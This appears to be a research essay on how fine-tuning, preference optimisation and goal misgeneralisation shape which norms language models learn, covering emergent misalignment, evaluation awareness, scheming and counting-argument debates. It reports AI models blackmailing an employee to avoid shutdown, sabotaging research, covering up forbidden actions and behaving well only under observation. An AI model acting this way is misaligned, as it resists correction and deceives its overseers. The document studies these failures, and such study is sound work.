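The model generates one token at a time, so π(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the product is 0.1 and the loss is 2.3. Gradient descent lowers the loss by making those tokens more probable. The writer's reasons for giving that answer affect the loss only if the answer includes them.

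When a model learns from rewards, it writes its own answers and a scoring system rates them. The scorer is often a second model that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for moving away from the old model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ old model)

KL is the divergence used in the PAC-Bayes bounds, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the objective is as high as possible, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. The quantity r(y) − β·ln(new probability / old probability), where r(y) is the reward for answer y, is then the same for every answer, and so

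new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose an honest answer gets a reward of 1, an evasive one gets 0, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of an honest answer by e², or about 7.4. A model that was honest 20% of the time becomes honest 65% of the time, but one that was honest once in a million times becomes honest only about seven times in a million. In practice, the second model would hardly ever produce an honest answer to reward. Rewards therefore work best on conduct that the model already shows now and then, while a demonstration can teach an answer that the model would never have written. The advantage of rewards is that people only have to recognise a better answer and don't have to write the ideal one.

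### Eighty answers

In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison at OpenAI showed in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* that a very small set of demonstrations can change a model's answers. They chose eight sensitive topics and wrote a position on each, guided by American and international human rights law. On human characteristics, for example, the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in 40 to 340 words each. Only ten were on topics the model had handled badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" The other 70 covered subjects like history, science and government policy.

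They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion weights on these answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned control models on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia. Each model then answered five new questions per topic, three times each. Three raters, who did not know which model had written an answer, scored how well it matched the position from 1 to 5. The models trained on the 80 answers scored significantly higher on every topic, and the largest models gained most. On an automatic measure of toxic language, the largest original model did worst, its fine-tuned version did best, and the control models were in between. Accuracy on most standard tests changed by no more than one percentage point.

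Forty questions are too few for a strong claim. Even if a model had answered all of them perfectly, the exact bound for error-free tests would only limit its failure rate on similar questions to 7.2%. The control is also weaker than it looks. The test and the 80 examples both used questions and answers, but the control passages were ordinary prose, so some of the difference may come from the control models' lack of practice in answering questions. Eighty well-written answers that ignored the positions would have been a better control.

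The change also spread unevenly. Solaiman and Dennison had the models complete phrases about different groups and recorded the most common descriptive word for each. For Muslims, the largest model's word changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", which replaces one bias with another, and some smaller fine-tuned models still produced words about terrorism.

Eighty answers can't contain much information about human rights. More likely, GPT-3 had already learned to produce these views from its original training text, like the models that Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned, and the examples made it produce them more often. This would explain why larger models gained more.

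### Which stage sets a model's opinions

Developers now typically train on far more demonstrations, then add a second stage, preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers labelled as preferred and rejected. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through both stages to find out which one determines the opinions a model expresses. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, covering 11 topics. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed, and its labels matched the researchers' on 92% of a sample of 100.

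Training on WildChat, a set of demonstrations taken from real conversations between people and an older ChatGPT model, raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Nearly all of the change came in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, raised the neutral share by only one point and the supportive share by 15. These shifts reflected the training data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and about 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. A developer who uses these datasets for their intended purpose, teaching models to follow instructions, also changes what the model says about immigration, perhaps without noticing.

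Preference optimisation with two popular datasets then had much less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which slightly understates it. In their figures for one of the datasets, one method raised support on the climate-change questions by 27 points and another by 20. Most shifts were smaller, though. A plausible reason is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differ in length, tone or style and take about the same position, so they contain little information about which position to prefer.

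To test this explanation, the researchers generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and marked the supportive answers as preferred. The result depended on the method:

- PPO trains with a separate reward model and the penalty described above. On immigration it left the smallest Llama model's support unchanged. Lowering β allowed larger shifts, as the formula predicts.
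- DPO needs no reward model. It directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the old model. It raised support by 53 points. With the labels reversed, so that training favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way.
- SimPO makes no comparison with the old model, and its training signal fades once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. It raised support by 15 points.

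The same preferences can produce quite different models. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of Google's Gemini that found a similar pattern for safety behaviour, where demonstrations accounted for most of the effect. Their own evidence covers opinions in written answers from models with at most eight billion weights. It may not hold for how a model acts when it has a task and tools.

### Bad examples that spread

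Training on a small set of bad examples can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow set of examples to look for a model that learned the narrow task without the broad harm. They found no convincing case of a model that fitted the examples at least as well and behaved better elsewhere. This suggests that the harm is hard to avoid with those examples, although another schedule might avoid it.

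They also compared the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads text, before and after fine-tuning. The shift on the evaluation questions overlapped moderately to strongly with the shift on the training prompts. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how the models processed text well beyond the training topic. One possible reason is an inductive bias towards simpler changes. A change that applies everywhere may be simpler for a network than one that applies only to code, and both fit the examples equally well.

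The effect is broad but uneven, since a fine-tuned model may answer one question badly and another normally. An average over a handful of questions can therefore overstate or understate the effect. Researchers should test many different questions and report the results for each. They also need to compare the model with one given the same amount of fine-tuning on harmless examples, to separate misalignment from the general damage fine-tuning can do.

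### Advice, documents and stories

If training on bad examples can affect a model's behaviour in other situations, training on good ones might too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of good examples on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. The main test places the model in fictional dilemmas where it acts on its own and can achieve its goal unethically. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair, so it can blackmail him. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of runs on average.

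The researchers blame a gap in Anthropic's earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction in which AIs misbehave. As evidence, they report that the model behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. This is a distribution shift, because the safety training examples came from a different population than the scenarios in which the model misbehaved.

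The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. This reduced its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with an added instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. The model also behaved well in these transcripts, but it more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

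In the best training set, a user faces an ethical problem and asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The AI itself faces no dilemma in these examples. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test.

The researchers also tried training on documents before any training on chats. Some of the documents discuss the constitution, and others are stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator describes the AI's reasons. The table compares the three approaches. The separate audit is an automated assessment of a wider range of misbehaviour.

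| Training material | Result on the dilemmas | Result on the separate audit |
|---|---|---|
| Cases like the test | 22% → 15%; about 3% with reasons, about 1% with reasons and more data | No reduction in misbehaviour |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 22% → about 1% | Lowest overall misbehaviour of the models compared |
| Documents about the constitution, with stories | Blackmail alone: 65% → 19% | Better on every measure, in combination with good chat examples |

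The last row is not comparable with the others because it covers only blackmail and the starting model had received much less training. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut bad behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although the stories were not about blackmail and many just described difficult conversations. The researchers wrote them to show good mental health, such as calm under criticism, but don't know whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

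The first row shows why a developer should not train on the test. Training on similar cases produced an excellent test result but did not improve the model's behaviour elsewhere, so the test could no longer reveal misbehaviour there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Those models also differed in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

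The advice works because of how the answers are written as well as their topic. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the trained model behaved badly in 19% of runs, hardly better than the original 22%.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models need to learn why an action is right. The comparison between 15% and 3% supports part of this, since both sets of transcripts show the model resisting the same kind of temptation. The comparison doesn't show that the trained model understands the reasons. Training rewards the model for predicting an explanation, and the model may learn to write ethical reflection before it acts, which alone could improve its actions. The researchers also checked whether models had only memorised the constitution. Models that recalled it better also gave better answers to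 open questions and blackmailed less. But models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a more advanced model.

Good conduct also has to last through later training. In an experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the documents and chat examples persisted through training that rewarded harmless behaviour. The researchers do not expect the documents and examples to protect a model whose later rewards encourage cheating.

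A failure rate near zero on the dilemmas is also limited evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere. Running the blackmail scenario a thousand times gives a precise estimate for that scenario only. Even if the three scenarios were independent random draws from all the temptations a model might meet, seeing no failures would be consistent with the model failing in up to 63% of them. The scenarios were not chosen at random, so even that limit may not hold. The separate audit covers more situations, but Anthropic designed both the audit and the training data. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.

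### A less hopeful assessment

Jack Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over to some very different situations, but only after many attempts that did not, including training on 10,000 transcripts of exemplary behaviour. Lindsey describes how such attempts usually turn out, but does so briefly in a statement of research priorities, without a rate or an experiment that others could check. The description also supports the case for Lindsey's own team. Still, better training has not eliminated bad conduct. Anthropic had used the methods from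 *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, and Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Lindsey adds a reason to expect audits to get harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. So an auditor who reads only a model's answers and written reasoning will see less of how it reached a decision.

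### How an outside reviewer weighed the evidence

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic uses this kind of evidence to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. It claims that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that serious misalignment across all situations would very likely have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations. Anthropic bases the second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment.

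Four such arguments are stronger evidence together if they are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each alone would cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third. Together they would cut the odds by a factor of 81 if their errors are independent, but perhaps by little more than a factor of three if one cause could make all four wrong. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could make several of the arguments wrong at once, and Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already raised the issue in March in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, where it disagreed mainly about how well the alignment assessment would detect problems in models that may know they are being tested.

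In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because training had given them good values or safeguards would stop them. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

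The reviewers' review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions before publication.

METR had previously judged a conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey that had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

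A model can be safe to use because its values are good, because people would catch any harmful behaviour, or because it can't do much damage. The third reason stops holding as models become more capable, so a developer who relies on it needs to measure capabilities again for every new model. Good results from alignment training can't yet replace those measurements.

### Predicting how a lesson will spread

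Developers often wrongly predict which conduct a set of training examples will change. Kutasov and colleagues were surprised by how little it helped to train on thousands of refusals in test-like cases, and by how much it helped to train on advice to users. They offer explanations for both results, but write that gaps in their understanding limit their ability to predict how the methods will work in new settings.

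The simplest way to predict how training will change a model is to examine the training examples. Bhatia and colleagues' measurements of the WildChat and Alpaca datasets would have correctly predicted which dataset would make a model more neutral on immigration and which would make it more supportive. A developer can make this check before spending anything on training. It works for topics that appear in the data, but it would not have predicted that training on insecure code affects a model's answers about other subjects.

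Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded the model's activations on each evaluation question before the narrow fine-tuning, and found that these could partly predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. This worked with activations from both the original pretrained model and the version trained to follow instructions. The variation in emergent misalignment between questions therefore seems to depend partly on how the model represents each question before it is trained on bad examples. If this holds up, a developer could use such predictions to choose which questions to test most thoroughly.

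A method for predicting how training will change a model's answers needs to be tested on training examples and questions that weren't used to develop it. If it only identifies the questions that models usually answer badly after training on insecure code, it may be useless for predicting the effects of training on documents about honesty. It also has to beat simple guesses, such as assuming that the answers to every question will change by the average amount. Lindsey's team now lists predicting how training will shape a model's alignment as one of the reasons for its work.

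## Whether examples can settle which norm a model learns

Kutasov and colleagues' 10,000 transcripts of good behaviour fit more than one norm. A model could learn from them never to blackmail anyone, or never to do so in a situation that looks like a test. If every transcript looks like a test, both norms fit all of them, so the transcripts can't settle which one the model has learned. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

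### Green, grue and addition

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented word, "grue". As *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) defines it, an object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for the first emerald dug up after that date.

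Goodman argued that simplicity depends on the language, so "green" is not simpler than "grue" just because its definition mentions no date. "Bleen" is "grue" with the colours swapped, and people who grew up with those two words would need a date to define "green". Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives their version of "all emeralds are green" as "all emeralds are grue before 1 January 2030 and bleen afterwards". He responds that people whose basic concepts fit the world badly should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. That works for emeralds, because anyone who expects a blue one will eventually dig up a green one, but a person with a mistaken norm gets no such correction unless other people object.

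Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, raised a related puzzle about addition. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) sets it out. Somebody who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

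On that reading the right answer is 5, and the reading fits every sum the person has ever done. The 2026 paper concludes that a model based only on finite past uses can't capture what a word means. If this argument works against language models, it works equally against the people Kripke's sceptic was talking about, because their past uses are finite too.

Kripke's puzzle is about what makes an answer correct, not what a learner will answer. On his reading of Wittgenstein, as *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises it, the standard comes from a public practice in which people agree in their answers and correct one another. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) infers that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does.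 It isn't obvious that this excludes language models, since people rate and correct their answers all the time. Even if it does, someone who relies on a model mainly needs to know what it will do with the next case.

A rival norm needn't be as contrived as quus. Suppose people rate a model's answers and mark down every deception they notice. The norm "never deceive anyone" fits most of their ratings, but "never deceive anyone who would notice" fits them at least as well, and fits better if any deception went unnoticed and earned a good rating.

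### Learners with the same bias

Nearly everyone who learns addition answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Children also learn not to lie or hit from a limited number of examples, and then largely agree about new cases. The usual explanation is that people have similar inductive biases. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes the suggestion that evolution shaped human perception to respond to properties worth tracking, so that green things seem alike to us and grue things don't. The examples then only have to pick out one rule among the few that people find natural. A teacher with the same bias can usually guess which rules those are and choose examples that distinguish between them.

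Whether networks share enough of this bias is an empirical question. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, cite an experiment in which a network was trained on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two numbers with up to four digits. It generalised to sums it had not seen, although a vast number of other functions fit the same 992 examples.

If the training sums are a random sample, a rule that differs from addition whenever either number is 9,900 or more will get about 20 of them wrong, so the data rule it out. Kripke's case is harder because his learner has seen no number above 56, which makes 68 + 57 a distribution shift.

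When new inputs differ from the training data, a network's bias can differ from what its developers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Both choices fit the training data, but if the developers wanted an agent that seeks lines, they got one that usually chooses by colour instead.

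Language models should be more likely than a maze agent to learn the intended norm, because they learn from human text, which is full of human concepts and rarely uses artificial ones like grue. But the text also describes people who are honest only while someone is watching. Pretraining therefore gives the model the intended norm along with many others that people find natural, and fine-tuning still has to select one. In the Deep Value Benchmark, models usually picked the surface feature over the value, and emergent misalignment shows that what a model learns from examples on one topic can change its behaviour on very different topics.

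### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, as skilfully as before.

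Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent's skills carry over to a new setting, but it uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. This can happen even when the reward is correct in every training environment, in which case better labels for those environments would not help. A skilled agent with the wrong goal can also do more damage than an incompetent one that gets stuck.

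The agent still picked up many coins by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels of this kind got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59% figure might have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin most of the time.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably. Varying the position doesn't always work so well. In a maze where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When the cheese could appear anywhere within a larger region around the corner, the agent still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. So an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the correlation is imperfect.

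A trained agent may not have a single goal. Training these agents involves an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, and the highest just before the wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been steering toward the states the critic valued most, the agent would have stopped at the wall. In all 114 trials that got that far, it walked through the wall and kept going right. The same examples had taught the critic to value reaching the wall and the actor to go right, and neither had learned to get the coin.

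In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the term in a way that covers systems trained without rewards. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform the task, but its behaviour there must fit some other goal. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

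One example is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the model first requested the two unknown values from the user. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The prompt also contained an instruction to give the answer once all values were known, so Gopher should have answered without a question.

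In another of their experiments, the examples contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, and that wasn't enough either. An agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned nothing. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had encountered levels without monsters, and they didn't make this mistake.

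Most of these experiments are small, and the researchers designed many of the shifts to elicit the failure, so they show that goal misgeneralisation happens but not how often. They suggest the same remedy as for preference data, which is to add training cases where the intended norm and its likely rivals call for different behaviour, but somebody has to think of the rival first. The 2023 follow-up describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any rewards there, and it went back for the coin where the standard agent got stuck. Unlabelled levels can show that the coin is no longer at the end of the level, but not which of the two the reward was for, so this method also depends on a suitable bias.

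### Faces and values

How worrying this is for human values depends partly on how close a learned approximation has to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that value is fragile because leaving out one component, such as our dislike of boredom, could make the ideal future a single perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look human. Yet networks that learn faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. People make that kind of mistake when they work from memory, as when a child draws a face without a nose or someone writes down human values and omits boredom. A network that learns from many examples makes smaller errors, spread over the whole.

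Grace adds that people probably learn much of their own morality from examples, so their moral differences arise in much the same way as a model's errors. If we can live with those differences, we could perhaps live with the errors, and more data would shrink them. She makes an exception for a model that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want, because its real values could be almost anything.

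Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". A face generator produces typical faces, but a system that acts on a learned value may search for whatever scores highest, and that search will find the scorer's mistakes. Suppose a learned scorer is accurate except on one plan in 10,000, which it rates above every good plan. A plan picked at random is almost certainly fine, but the best-scoring of 100,000 plans is almost certainly one of the roughly ten bad ones.

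A defender of Grace can say that nobody uses face generators in this way, and that the face such a model rates most probable looks normal. Each side is right about a different kind of system. Grace's analogy suits a model that imitates good conduct, because such a model resembles the generator. Soares's objection applies to a system that generates many plans and carries out the one a learned judge rates highest, and it gets stronger the more plans the system compares. Belrose and Pope, who are on the optimistic side of this debate, describe such a system, in which a hospital's planner picks the plan that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect that, with enough plans to choose from, the planner would settle on something like having staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. They use the example to argue that heavy optimisation needn't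 lead to a plot against the hospital. The example does support that claim, but the chosen plan still leaves patients without their operations.

### Counting the bad goals

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming (behaving well during training in order to gain power later) discusses another argument for pessimism, the "counting argument". The argument is that a great many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, and a schemer with any of them would get high reward, whereas a model that gets high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. Because there are more ways to be a schemer, we should expect training to produce one, other things equal.

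Belrose and Pope reply with a parody whose false conclusion is that training should be expected to produce a network that fails on new inputs. Its premise is that far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new inputs than succeed. For the addition problem, the share of fitting functions that get even half of the new sums right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet ordinary training produces networks that generalise, even though networks that fail are possible. Researchers who rewarded a network for doing badly on held-out data got one with near-perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on new inputs. Belrose and Pope argue that the mistake is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, which is also the weak point of the no-free-lunch theorem. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

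People who replied to their essay accept some of this. Carlsmith defends a looser version of the argument with a story about Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing else, we should think there's a good chance he chose a Chinese one. Bob also went golfing, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure, but that tells us little about where he ate. Similarly, training avoids functions that fail on new inputs, but this is evidence against scheming only if the preference responsible also counts against schemers. The usual candidate is a preference for simplicity, which might not count against them because a schemer's goal could be very simple.

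Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, objects that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs or weight settings. A simple function has a huge number of these, since most of a long program for it can be filler. With this count, the argument implies that networks generalise, so the parody fails. Madhow and Wang's error bound rests on a similar count. But counting this way also makes the original argument harder to establish, because someone would have to show that schemers take up more of the weight settings that training can reach, and nobody has done that for a realistic network.

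Steven Byrnes's reply seems the most important for anyone who wants to learn a model's norms from its behaviour. A capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal is, so every goal is compatible with every training example. Adding randomly placed coins to the training data corrects an agent that simply runs right, but it would not correct one that collects coins because it has worked out that it is being trained. Byrnes concedes that such scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agents, and that if it isn't a realistic possibility for other reasons, counting goals provides negligible evidence.

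*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) explains why these exchanges are so hard to settle. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no meaning until someone specifies how to pick the chord, and the same is true of a random goal. In the discussion below the post, its author still allows that counting provides some evidence, but says this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers train a system.

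The parody seems to defeat any confident prediction of scheming from counting alone. But it does not seem to justify Belrose and Pope's 0.1% estimate for scheming, because the success they cite is on held-out inputs, where a schemer and an honest model would give the same answers. Matthew Barnett also finds the counting argument weak, but he considers such confidence premature and points out that scheming could arise more mundanely, if developers reward it by mistake.

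### Predicting a norm and acting on it

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three claims about a model, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

The first claim is that the model can predict the norm, meaning what people would judge right in a new case. Grace's analogy supports this claim directly, and so do the results on moral judgements, including those of Alizadeh and colleagues, who needed no human labels. Grue-like alternatives are not a serious obstacle, because a developer can collect people's verdicts on new cases and bound the error rate. Faces are easier in one respect, though, because people agree almost perfectly on what a face is but much less on what is right.

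A model that can predict what a norm requires need not act on it, just as a fraudster can know what an honest person would do and not do it. The second claim, that the model acts on the norm in ordinary cases, therefore needs evidence about conduct. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points, even though it received its rewards as inputs. A developer can still bound the model's failure rate on situations drawn from the population of use, whichever norm it has learned. But a model with a grue-like norm, which departs from the intended one after a certain date, passes without deception until then, and the bound doesn't cover what it does afterwards.

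The third claim is that the model acts on the norm under every pressure, including untested temptations and inputs designed to make it fail. Soares's and Byrnes's objections are to this claim. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue against it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they say that training will leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn reward in training and turn catastrophic in more powerful systems or on unfamiliar inputs. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks this concern is serious but finds it less worrying than they do, especially for systems of intermediate capability. A single failure refutes the third claim, but no sample of behaviour can establish it, because it covers every input.

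People don't meet this standard either. Barnett points out that politicians routinely pretend to hold more popular values than their own, and that society suffers some harm from this and spends resources to limit it. Grace notes that even particularly bad people mostly behave, because doing so is in their interest. Both observations are about people who can be caught and punished, and Grace expects such incentives to restrain fewer of the more capable AI systems.
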